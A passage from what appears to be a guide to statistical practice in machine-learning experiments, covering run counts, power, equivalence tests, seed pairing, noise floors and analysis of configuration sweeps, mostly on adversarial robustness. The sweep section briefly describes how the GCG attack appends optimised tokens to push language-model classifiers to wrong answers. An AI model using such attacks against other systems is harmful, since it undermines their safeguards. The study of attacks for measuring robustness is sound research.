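| 2 | ± 4.3s | 5.7σ | 0.4s to 32s |
| 3 | ± 2.3s | 3.1σ | 0.5s to 6.3s |
| 5 | ± 1.5s | 2.0σ | 0.6s to 2.9s |
| 10 | ± 0.9s | 1.3σ | 0.7s to 1.8s |

For a measured gain of 2 points with s = 1, the interval is −0.3 to 4.3 points with three runs per method and 0.5 to 3.5 with five. Adding a third run nearly halves the width of the two-run interval, mainly because it improves the estimate of the spread.

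Three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per method. That number would fall to three if the true standard deviation were 2.3 points and rise to more than 400 if it were 27.7.

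If both methods are equally noisy, combining their runs improves the estimate of the standard deviation. Three runs of each method then give as good an estimate as five runs of one.

### How many runs a gain requires

The difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and a test calls it significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gains scatter around the true gain Δ. For 80% of them to exceed the threshold, Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it:

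Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. In the next table, the first figure is this formula's result, rounded up. The figure in brackets is the number of runs a t-test needs when the researchers must also estimate σ.

| Between-run standard deviation | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points |
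|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 (3) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) |
| 1 point | 16 (17) | 4 (6) | 1 (3) |
| 3 points | 142 (143) | 36 (37) | 6 (7) |

The formula fails when n is small because it treats σ as known. Four runs per method would detect a gain of two standard deviations only about 65% of the time, not the 80% the formula gives, and a single run provides no estimate of σ.

The first row resembles multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where two runs per method would have been enough to detect ADR's gain of 2.3 points. The third row is closer to Chang and colleagues' language models. Their separately pretrained models had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so detecting a 5-point drop in the non-refusal rate would take about nine base models with the defence and nine without it.

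Reinforcement learning for language models can be noisier still. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the subject, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains in this field are about 2 points, but hardly anyone does about 100 runs per method.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated comparisons of single runs. They accepted a new method if it beat the baseline by about two standard deviations, which matched the average published improvement in their five tasks. This rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better than the baseline and rejected about 75% of methods good enough to beat it in at least three out of four paired runs. They recommend 29 runs per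 method to detect an advantage of that size, which is a gain of about one standard deviation. Their figure is higher than the table's 17 mainly because they want to detect the gain 95% of the time.

A small pilot experiment can help researchers choose the number of runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (*How Many Random Seeds?*, 2018) compared two versions of an algorithm that learns by trial and error to control a simulated running robot. With five runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.1). From the spread of the scores, Colas and colleagues calculated that five runs each would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time. With ten runs each, p fell to 0.0037.

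They also warn that small pilots tend to underestimate the noise. A standard deviation from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, an error that large cut the calculated number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most researchers could run for a large network.

The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on a task in small grid worlds. About ten runs of each were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. If each run were scored only on whether the agent had learned the task, yes or no, detecting the same difference would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from chance during the evaluation. Counting how many defended models "held" could lose information in the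 same way.

### Why significant gains are often exaggerated

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show that significant results from small, noisy experiments can mislead. They recommend calculating the Type S error rate, which is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio, which is the average factor by which a significant estimate overstates the true effect.

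Suppose a defence truly gains 1 point, σ is 1 point and the researchers train three networks per method. The standard error of the measured gain is √(2/3), or 0.82 points. Even if the researchers know σ, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 × 0.82 = 1.6 points to be significant, so any significant gain overstates the true one by at least 60%. About 23% of such experiments would find a significant difference, and their measured gain would average 2.1 points.

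The distortion is worse for smaller effects. If the true gain is 0.2 points, about 6% of experiments show a significant difference. Those differences average 1.9 points in size, almost ten times the true gain, and about a quarter of them favour the baseline.

When researchers must also estimate σ, only about 16% of experiments detect the 1-point gain. To be significant, a gain must then exceed 2.3 times the measured spread, so experiments whose runs happen to agree closely are more likely to pass. If mostly significant results are published, the published gains will be too large and the noise estimates too small. Researchers who planned a replication around the average published gain of 2.1 points would choose four to six runs per method, but they would need 17.

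Exaggeration is negligible when the experiment can easily detect the true gain. With σ = 0.2 and three runs per method, the threshold is 0.32 points, and almost every estimate of a 1-point gain exceeds it. ADR's measured gain is therefore unlikely to be inflated in this way.

These measures are disputed. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use them directly, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum worthwhile size. That test suits claims about defences. ADR's interval of 2.1 to 2.6 points shows a gain of at least 2 points. An interval of 0.5 to 3.5 would show that a defence helps, but not that it gains a full point. The exaggeration ratio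 is still useful for judging published gains, because significant results are more likely to be published.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

When a test finds no significant difference between two methods, either there is no meaningful difference or the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. Researchers often conclude from such a result that the methods perform equally well. But with three runs per method and σ = 1, a test would miss a true 1-point gain 84% of the time.

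Equivalence testing separates the two cases. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference they would ignore in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest and recommends fixing it in advance. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, of whether the true difference is below δ and whether it is above −δ. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

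Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, applied these tests to public collections of trained models. One collection contains small CIFAR-10 networks, and another, MultiBERTs, contains 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained separately and then fine-tuned on several tasks. In the next table, SST-2 involves judging film reviews, and MNLI and RTE involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All differences are in percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

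| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Equivalent |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Different, but equivalent in practice |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Different, equivalence undecided |
| Shorter or longer pretraining, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Undecided |

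The first and last comparisons found no significant difference, but only the first is evidence of equality. The RTE results are compatible with both no effect and a loss of 9 points.

If two methods are truly equal, an 80% chance of certifying this requires about

n ≈ 17.1 σ²/δ²

runs per method. Knopov and Shvai raise any answer below five to five, because the approximation is unreliable for fewer runs. The number grows quickly if the methods differ slightly. Their work began with a published comparison of two training methods that differed by 0.006 in AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups of images, with a margin of 0.01. That comparison used two runs per method, which gave it about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence even if the methods were identical. Twelve runs per method would have raised the chance to 80%. If the true difference were the one measured, 80% would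 take about 42.

It is much easier to show that two defences are equivalent when results vary little between training runs. With the standard deviation of 0.20 points from Wu and colleagues' plain adversarial training, five runs per method give a 90% confidence interval of about ±0.24 points around the difference in averages. Researchers could then conclude that the defences are equivalent to within half a point if their averages differed by 0.26 points or less.

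### A thousand runs of one network

Knopov and Shvai also used 1,000 copies of one small CIFAR-10 network that differ only in their seed. Clean accuracy averaged 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points. The network is far weaker than a modern classifier and was not attacked, so these figures do not describe the noise in robust accuracy. But 1,000 runs are enough to show the shape of the distribution, while three or five are too few.

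The distribution has a long lower tail, with a skewness of −1.80 compared with 0 for a bell curve. Most runs finish near the median, but a tenth finish at least 2 points below it, and the worst finishes 8 points below. A set of three runs has a 73% chance of including none from the lowest tenth, so a small sample usually makes training look steadier than it is.

Researchers would need 33 runs per method to have an 80% chance of certifying equality within 1 point. Knopov and Shvai checked this by repeatedly drawing two groups of 33 runs from the collection. Both groups came from the same recipe, so the true difference was zero, and the test certified equality 79.9% of the time.

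Planning the experiment from a pilot, as a researcher without 1,000 runs would have to, gave less favourable results. A pilot of five runs per method usually underestimated the spread, and the median plan had 24 runs per method instead of 33. Experiments planned this way certified equality only 60% of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the success rate to 78%, but the median plan then required 39 runs per method.

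A companion collection has ten seeds for each of many configurations. Knopov and Shvai compared two optimisers and, separately, two activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). Using all ten pairs of runs, they established in both comparisons that the two options were equal to within 1 point. They then repeated the test on every subset of two, three and five pairs.

| Pairs of runs | Subsets that certify equal optimisers | Subsets that certify equal activation functions |
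|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% |

A researcher with only two or three of these pairs could almost never have shown that the methods were equivalent. The percentages describe subsets of the same ten pairs, so they would differ somewhat in a new set of runs.

### When all runs share one test set

When estimating noise to plan an experiment, it is a mistake to add the binomial test-set error to the standard deviation between runs if all the runs share one test set. Part of the test-set error cancels in the comparison, and the standard deviation between runs already includes the rest.

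On SST-2, the 25 BERT models averaged 92.0% accuracy on 872 test sentences. The binomial standard error is 0.92 points, but the standard deviation between models was 0.49 points, because all 25 models classified the same 82% of the sentences correctly and those sentences raise every score equally. Five runs per method are enough to show that two methods' accuracies differ by less than 1 point on this test set. Including the binomial error would raise the requirement to 20 runs per method.

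A conclusion from a shared test set strictly applies only to that test set. Estimating a defence's benefit on new images adds an error from the choice of test images, which more training runs do not reduce. If the benefit, averaged over many runs, varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this standard error is 20/√10,000 = 0.2 points with 10,000 test images and about 0.6 points with 1,000.

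Bouthillier and colleagues prefer repeated random divisions of the data into training and test sets. In their experiments, drawing new data changed scores more than any other random factor, while changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Using new divisions would test whether a result holds beyond a leaderboard's fixed split, but the scores would no longer be directly comparable with published ones.

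### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can also train the baseline and the defended network with the same seed and analyse the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between scores that share a seed, and both methods have standard deviation σ, the variance of this difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, so half as many runs give the same standard error. A correlation of zero changes nothing, and a negative one increases the variance.

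Pairing works well when the seed fixes conditions that affect both methods alike. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared economic policies in a simulation where the seed determined the starting conditions and random events. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one training objective, a universal basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis showed that inequality fell.

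Sharing a seed does less to make two neural networks alike when their training methods differ. They may start from the same weights, but in Jordan's experiments, changing one weight slightly had almost the same effect as changing the seed. If the defence draws extra random numbers, the two networks may also be trained on the images in a different order.

Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 for the two optimisers and −0.44 for the two activation functions. With ten pairs, neither is distinguishable from zero, so they are not evidence that pairing is generally harmful. If these were the true values, establishing equality within 1 point would take 36 runs in total with pairing and 28 without it for the optimisers, and 28 with pairing and 20 without it for the activation functions.

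Pairing also has a drawback when there are few runs. Researchers have to estimate the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores, so t is larger. With three runs per method, t rises from 2.78 to 4.30, and the paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. This threshold falls to about 0.31 with five runs and 0.14 with ten. Bouthillier and colleagues advise, "In doubt, it is better to pair," which is reasonable for the 29 runs they recommend but not for three.

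Pairing is more likely to help when the two methods share something substantial, such as a pretrained base model. In the SST-2 comparison of learning rates, each pair started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, and the correlation was 0.48 over 25 pairs. Researchers need to choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before seeing the scores, because picking the more favourable one afterwards makes false positives more likely.

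### Measuring the noise floor

The most direct way to find the noise floor is to compare the baseline with itself. Colas and colleagues demonstrated this with two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, presented as two different algorithms, and the test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a similar result for ten runs of one algorithm split into two groups of five (p = 0.0016). That test averaged over the whole course of training, so its p-value is not directly comparable with one based on final scores.

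Colas and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Train the baseline 2n times, changing only the seed.
2. Divide the scores at random into two groups of n and compare them as if they came from different methods.
3. Repeat the division many times, recording the differences and how often the test calls them significant.

The differences show what the experiment produces when there is no effect, so the share of significant results is the actual false-positive rate. Colas and colleagues applied the procedure to 42 runs. When they compared five runs with five, a t-test that allows unequal variances gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, gave them about 10% of the time. They therefore advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

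Even a few baseline runs show roughly how much scores vary through training noise. Wu and colleagues' five plain networks scored between 52.28% and 52.80%. The median difference between two of these networks is 0.22 points, and the largest is 0.52. Averages of two runs differ by at most 0.36 points. A 0.3-point gain from a single run of a new defence would therefore be well within the range of training noise.

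The noise floor depends on the score as well as the model. Across Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A noise floor measured for clean accuracy therefore can't replace one measured for robust accuracy, and a floor measured under one attack may be wrong for another.

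Each repeat also has to redo every random step that could favour one method, including the choice of settings and checkpoint. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating an automated search for settings caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. In their experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights estimated a method's average performance no more precisely than two runs that varied everything, including the data and the search. Some of the shared error cancels when two methods are compared, but an error from tuning one of them badly does not.

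Extra baseline runs also make the comparison more precise. With three defended and three baseline runs, the 95% interval extends 2.3s either side of the difference. Adding nine baseline runs reduces this to 1.4s, about the same as with five runs of each method, if both methods are equally noisy. A research group that tests several defences can reuse the same 12 baseline runs, but an unlucky set would then distort every comparison in the same direction.

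A difference well above the noise floor can still have an unexpected cause. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, an agent with memory beat one without it by 25 points over 30 seeds. But the agent with memory was also larger and could keep track of time, which helped because each episode had a time limit. A memory-free agent of the same size that received the current time step scored within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps.

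## What a sweep over many configurations can show

A sweep trains models in many configurations, which may differ in size, architecture, data or settings, usually with only a few runs of each. The best configuration can easily be misleading, because among many comparisons some come out well by chance. But together the runs can establish an average effect or a trend that no single configuration could.

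### Ten sizes of one language model

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger language models are harder to attack. They took ten models from the Pythia family, pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, and replaced the last layer to turn them into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including detecting spam, judging film reviews, checking a password and deciding which of two words is longer. For each size and task, they fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples with at least three seeds.

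Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly replaces one of them with a token that pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. The attack success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family of models, and a second attack, BEAST, which builds its added text one token at a time.

The median attack success rate over seeds did not fall steadily with model size. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, called the pattern for undefended models "a mess" and "quite noisy".

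Howe and colleagues show the spread between seeds as a band from the lowest score to the highest. With three runs, this band understates the spread, because a fourth run would fall outside it half the time. An earlier version of the paper reports that the variance of the success rate barely changed when they cut the test set for adversarially trained models from 2,000 texts to 200. At a success rate of 50%, that cut raises the binomial standard error from 1.1 to 3.5 points, so the success rate probably differed by several points between seeds.

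With that much noise, a few reversals between neighbouring sizes are only weak evidence against a steady trend. Suppose the true attack success rate fell by 2 points from each size to the next and the standard deviation between seeds was 5 points. The difference between two medians of three runs would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so each of the nine steps would have a 34% chance of showing a rise. On average, about three reversals would appear even though every larger model was truly more robust.

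The seeds also leave out variation from pretraining, which is important because all the runs at one size start from the same pretrained model. A new pretraining run can change a model's weaknesses considerably, as Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model is unusually weak on spam, the cause could be its size or its pretraining run, and more fine-tuning seeds would not separate the two. For a claim about size, the sweep's thirty models therefore count as ten independent ones.

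Fitting a trend across all ten sizes uses the data better than comparing pairs of sizes. For each size, Howe and colleagues fitted a line relating the log-odds of a successful attack to the logarithm of the attacker's compute. A steeper line means that extra compute helps the attacker more. They then fitted how this steepness changes with model size. The table gives the change in steepness for a tenfold increase in parameters, with R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, in brackets. A negative value means that extra compute helps the attacker less against larger models.

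| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 (0.78) | – | – | – |
| More helpful conversation | −0.33 (0.80) | – | – | – |
| More harmless conversation | −0.24 (0.18) | −0.09 (0.06) | +0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.47) |
| Spam | −0.08 (0.09) | +0.14 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.33) | +0.25 (0.32) |
| Password match | −0.02 (0.00) | – | – | – |
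| Word length | +0.07 (0.02) | – | – | – |

Eight of the 12 values are negative. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time, so the signs are no evidence of a general benefit. The fits for film reviews and helpfulness are much stronger. Each has one point for each of ten sizes and a p-value below 0.001, which remains convincing after allowing for 12 tests. Attackers therefore get a smaller return against larger models on some tasks, and the final version accordingly says that size alone does not guarantee robustness.

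Other conclusions in the final version hold in nearly every configuration. More compute raised the attacker's success rate smoothly at all sizes. On several tasks, adversarial training cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same robustness. On spam, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own compute. This was true at all nine sizes tested. If the sizes were independent, nine results in the same direction would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

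Consistent results across model sizes can partly make up for a lack of seeds. Because of the cost, Howe and colleagues used only one seed to test whether training against text added at the end of a prompt protects against text added at the start. The training did not reliably protect models of any size, so a second seed would be unlikely to reverse the finding.

Two claims changed between versions. In the 2024 talk, Gleave said that doubling the compute for adversarial training also doubles the compute an attacker needs, but the final version finds that the attacker's compute less than doubles. In the earlier version, training against random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG, but in the final version the smaller models benefited more. Howe and colleagues had also changed the training procedure and used many more GCG steps, so this reversal could come from the new protocol,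 from noise or from both.

### The best of 24 configurations

A hypothetical sweep shows how large a gain chance alone can produce. Suppose researchers compare a defence with a baseline in 24 configurations, training three networks per method in each. The standard deviation between runs is 1 point, and the defence has no effect in any configuration.

Each measured gain has a standard error of √(2/3), or 0.82 points. The largest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration shows a gain of

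1.95 × 0.82 ≈ 1.6 points.

With one run per method, the standard error is 1.41 points and the best gain averages about 2.75. The table shows how these figures depend on the number of configurations. The last column gives the chance that at least one comparison has a p-value below 0.05.

| Configurations | Average best gain, three runs per method | Average best gain, one run per method | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 |
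|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40% |
| 24 | 1.6 | 2.75 | 71% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 99% |

Some of the significant results would favour the baseline. The chance that at least one of the 24 favours the defence is 46%.

Picking the best configuration also inflates real effects. If the defence truly gained 1 point in every configuration, the largest measured gain would be about 2.6 points, and a paper could accurately report an improvement of "up to 2.6 points". A reader can't judge such a figure without knowing how many configurations the researchers tried, including those they didn't report.

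### What the average over configurations adds

The average gain over all 24 configurations involves no selection. If the errors are independent and the defence has the same effect everywhere, its standard error is

0.82/√24 ≈ 0.17 points.

The sweep would then detect a true gain of about half a point 80% of the time. With a single configuration and three runs per method, the true gain would have to be about 3 points to be detected as often.

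A defence may help some configurations more than others. If its true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured gains have a variance of 1 + 2/3, and the standard error of the average rises to √(1.67/24), or 0.26 points. The standard error of 0.17 is still correct for a claim about the average over these 24 configurations, but 0.26 is correct for a claim about similar configurations that nobody has tried, because another 24 would have different true effects.

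A sign test needs fewer assumptions and does not require normally distributed scores. It counts the configurations in which the defence did better and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For 18 gains in 24 configurations, the two-sided p-value is 0.02, and for 17 it is 0.06. Because the test ignores the size of each gain, a few collapsed runs cannot dominate it. But it would detect a true gain of half a point in every configuration only about 52% of the time, compared with about 85% for a test of the average.

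The sweep also gives a much better estimate of the noise. Pooling the 48 groups of three runs narrows the range for the true standard deviation to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the measured one, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for a single group. With this estimate, the 95% interval for a single configuration's gain shrinks from ±2.3 to ±1.6 points. Pooling works only if the noise is similar across configurations, which is a poor assumption when some are close to collapse.

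### One baseline for every comparison

To save compute, researchers may train the baseline once and compare every version of the defence with it. All 24 measured gains then include the same error from that one baseline run.

Suppose the defence has no effect, each version has three runs, and the single baseline run is 1 point below the baseline's true average. A version then appears worse than the baseline only if its average is more than 1 point below its true average, which happens about 4% of the time. About 23 of the 24 versions would therefore show a gain. A sign test that treated the versions as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000003, although a baseline run at least this low occurs about one time in six. If the experiment were repeated many times with a new baseline run each time, the sign test would give a p-value below 0.05 more than 70% of the time.

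The average gain has the same weakness. Its standard error is

√(1/72 + 1) ≈ 1.0 point,

where 1/72 comes from the 72 defended runs and 1 from the baseline. Adding more versions of the defence hardly helps.

Configurations that differ in architecture or data each need their own baseline. Versions of one defence on the same network can reasonably share a baseline if it has enough runs. The most efficient number is roughly the runs per version times the square root of the number of versions. For 24 versions with three runs each, that is 3 × √24, or about 15 baseline runs. The standard error of each comparison would then be 0.63 points, compared with 0.82 for three baseline runs per version, and the baseline would take about a fifth of the compute. The comparisons would still share any error in the baseline, but Dunnett's test, a standard method for comparing several treatments with one control,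 allows for this.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average gain, the variation between configurations and the training noise at the same time. Hagmann and Riezler recommended such models for machine-learning experiments in 2023. For a sweep, a simple version is

score = aᵢ + (τ + bᵢ) · D + e,

where D is 1 for a defended run and 0 for a baseline run. The term aᵢ is the baseline's average score in configuration i, τ is the average gain, bᵢ is the amount by which the gain in configuration i differs from τ, and e is the run's random error. The model treats the bᵢ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, ω.

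When every configuration has the same number of runs, the model gives the same average gain as simple averaging. It is more useful when runs are missing or configurations share something, such as a dataset. Suppose the 24 configurations are eight settings on each of three datasets, and the benefit varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1 point but hardly varies between settings. The sweep then contains only three independent examples of that variation, so the standard error for a claim about new datasets is √(1/3 + 0.17²), or 0.60 points, not 0.26. Adding a term for each dataset accounts for this. Howe and colleagues' sweep would need a similar term for each pretrained model.

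The model also supplies a better estimate for each configuration. Suppose the 24 gains average 0.5 points, have a standard deviation of 1.0 and reach 2.5 in the best configuration. Training noise alone contributes a variance of 2/3, which leaves 1.0 − 0.67 = 0.33 for real differences. Only a third of the variation between the measured gains is real, so the model moves each gain two-thirds of the way towards the average. This is called shrinkage:

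estimated gain = average gain + B · (measured gain − average gain), with B = ω²/(ω² + 2σ²/n).

For the best configuration, this gives 0.5 + 0.33 × 2.0, or about 1.2 points, less than half the measured gain. If the gains varied no more than noise alone would produce, B would be zero and the estimate for every configuration would be the average gain. With many runs per configuration, B approaches 1 and the estimates stay close to the measured gains.

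Even 24 configurations determine B only roughly. In this example, the data are compatible with values of B from 0 to about 0.66, so the estimate for the best configuration could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 points. Shrinkage also assumes the configurations are broadly alike. If one differs for a known reason, such as much more training data, pulling its gain towards the others may hide a real effect.

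### Correcting for many tests

Researchers who want to identify which configurations a defence works in have to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by that number. With 24 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/24, or about 0.0021, to keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

This is demanding with three runs per method. If the researchers estimate the noise from the whole sweep, a gain has to exceed about 2.6 points when σ = 1. If they estimate it separately in each configuration, a gain has to exceed 5.8 times the measured spread, so even large effects would usually fall below the threshold.

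The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, not the chance of having any. The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth with k × 0.05/24. They accept the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold, along with all smaller ones. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.012 and all others are above 0.05. Only 0.001 passes under Bonferroni. The first three pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.005 is below 3 × 0.05/24 = 0.00625 while 0.012 is above 4 × 0.05/24 ≈ 0.0083.

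A claim that the defence helps on average needs only one test and no correction for multiple comparisons, provided the researchers chose that test before seeing the results.

### Confirming a winner with fresh seeds

The most convincing check on a selected configuration is to train it again. If the 1.6-point gain of the best of the 24 configurations were due to chance, new runs of both the defence and the baseline would show no gain on average, and a test on those runs alone would have the usual 5% false-positive rate. The researchers should leave out the runs that led to the selection, because averaging three old runs per method with three new ones would still show a gain of 0.8 points on average.

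The number of fresh runs should depend on the shrunken gain. In the earlier example, the best configuration had a measured gain of 2.5 points but an estimated true gain of 1.2. Researchers who planned for 2.5 points would choose four runs per method. If the true gain were 1.2, they would detect it only about 30% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke. They would need about 12 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

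To remove any advantage that comes from suiting the test images, the researchers also need new images.

### More configurations or more seeds

The invented sweep used 144 training runs. The table shows other ways to divide 144 runs, with σ = 1 throughout. The third column gives the standard error of the average gain if the defence has the same effect in every configuration, and the fourth gives it if the effects vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 1 point.

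| Configurations | Runs per method in each | Average gain, constant effect | Average gain, varying effects | One configuration's gain | Average best gain with no true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

If a defence has the same effect in every configuration, the way a fixed number of training runs is divided between configurations and seeds does not change how precisely the average effect is estimated. If the effect varies, using more configurations with fewer seeds each always gives a more precise estimate of the average effect, because extra seeds reduce only the training noise. But with fewer seeds, the gain in any one configuration is less certain, and the configuration with the largest measured gain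 looks better than it is.

With one run per method, the spread of the 72 gains also mixes real differences with noise, so the researchers cannot tell whether the defence works better in some settings or whether the scores are just unstable. Two runs per method solve this and raise the standard error of the average only from 0.20 to 0.24 points. Many configurations with two or three runs each are therefore a sensible choice for a general claim about a defence. A developer who will use only one configuration should use the whole budget on it.

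The calculation assumes that every run takes the same amount of compute and that the baseline is equally well tuned everywhere. Each new configuration may need its own search for settings, which can take more compute than several extra seeds. If researchers skip that search only for the baseline, a wider sweep will measure the resulting bias more precisely without removing it.

### How other sweeps report repeated runs

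Howe and colleagues show the range over seeds at most points, which some other large comparisons do not. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 222 trained image classifiers, covering 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures, to compare adversarial training with methods that train on random perturbations. Its main tables give one value per method without a spread.

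For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a method called CLP has the best AutoAttack score, 49.05%, and TRADES is second with 48.99%. If seed noise is as large as in Wu and colleagues' plain runs, two single runs of equally good methods would typically differ by more than this 0.06-point lead, so the lead is almost no evidence of which method is better. Plain adversarial training, at 46.34%, is clearly behind both in these runs, although different settings could account for the gap.

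The benchmark's main conclusion does not depend on such small differences. The methods that train on random perturbations scored 0% under AutoAttack in that comparison, and Zhang and colleagues found that these methods gave near-zero robustness across all datasets and architectures. Adversarial training also protected networks against random perturbations. With uniform noise of up to 0.12 on each colour value, well beyond the training budget, adversarially trained networks kept at least 93% of their correct answers, compared with 70% for networks trained on uniform noise.

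Training noise affects neural networks and kernel machines unequally. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. One common version, kernel ridge regression, finds its weights by solving a system of linear equations, so training it twice on the same data gives the same model, apart from rounding. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also tested an approximation that uses randomly drawn features, and averaged its results over ten seeds. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on unattacked validation images, which avoids selecting settings because of a robustness score that was high by chance.

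Yadav and colleagues report that kernel machines beat ordinarily trained neural networks by up to 40 points on tasks with several classes and up to 70 on tasks with two. Seed noise is very unlikely to explain gaps of that size, but these are the largest of many comparisons, so we can infer little from them about the typical gap. A dataset with ten classes has 45 pairs, and they tested all of them on three datasets, at several attack budgets. The pairs are not independent, because each class appears in nine of them. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines did better on four of five randomly chosen pairs, by up to 4 points. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time, so the count alone is no evidence of an advantage there.

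Some sweeps compare models that other people have already trained, so the researchers cannot add seeds. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 published vision models on altered images, including ones with shifted colours, geometric masks and blur. At first, a tenfold increase in training data appeared to lower the attack success rate by 3.16 points. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). When the same fit included model size, the effect of ten times more data fell to 0.46 points, while ten times more parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points.

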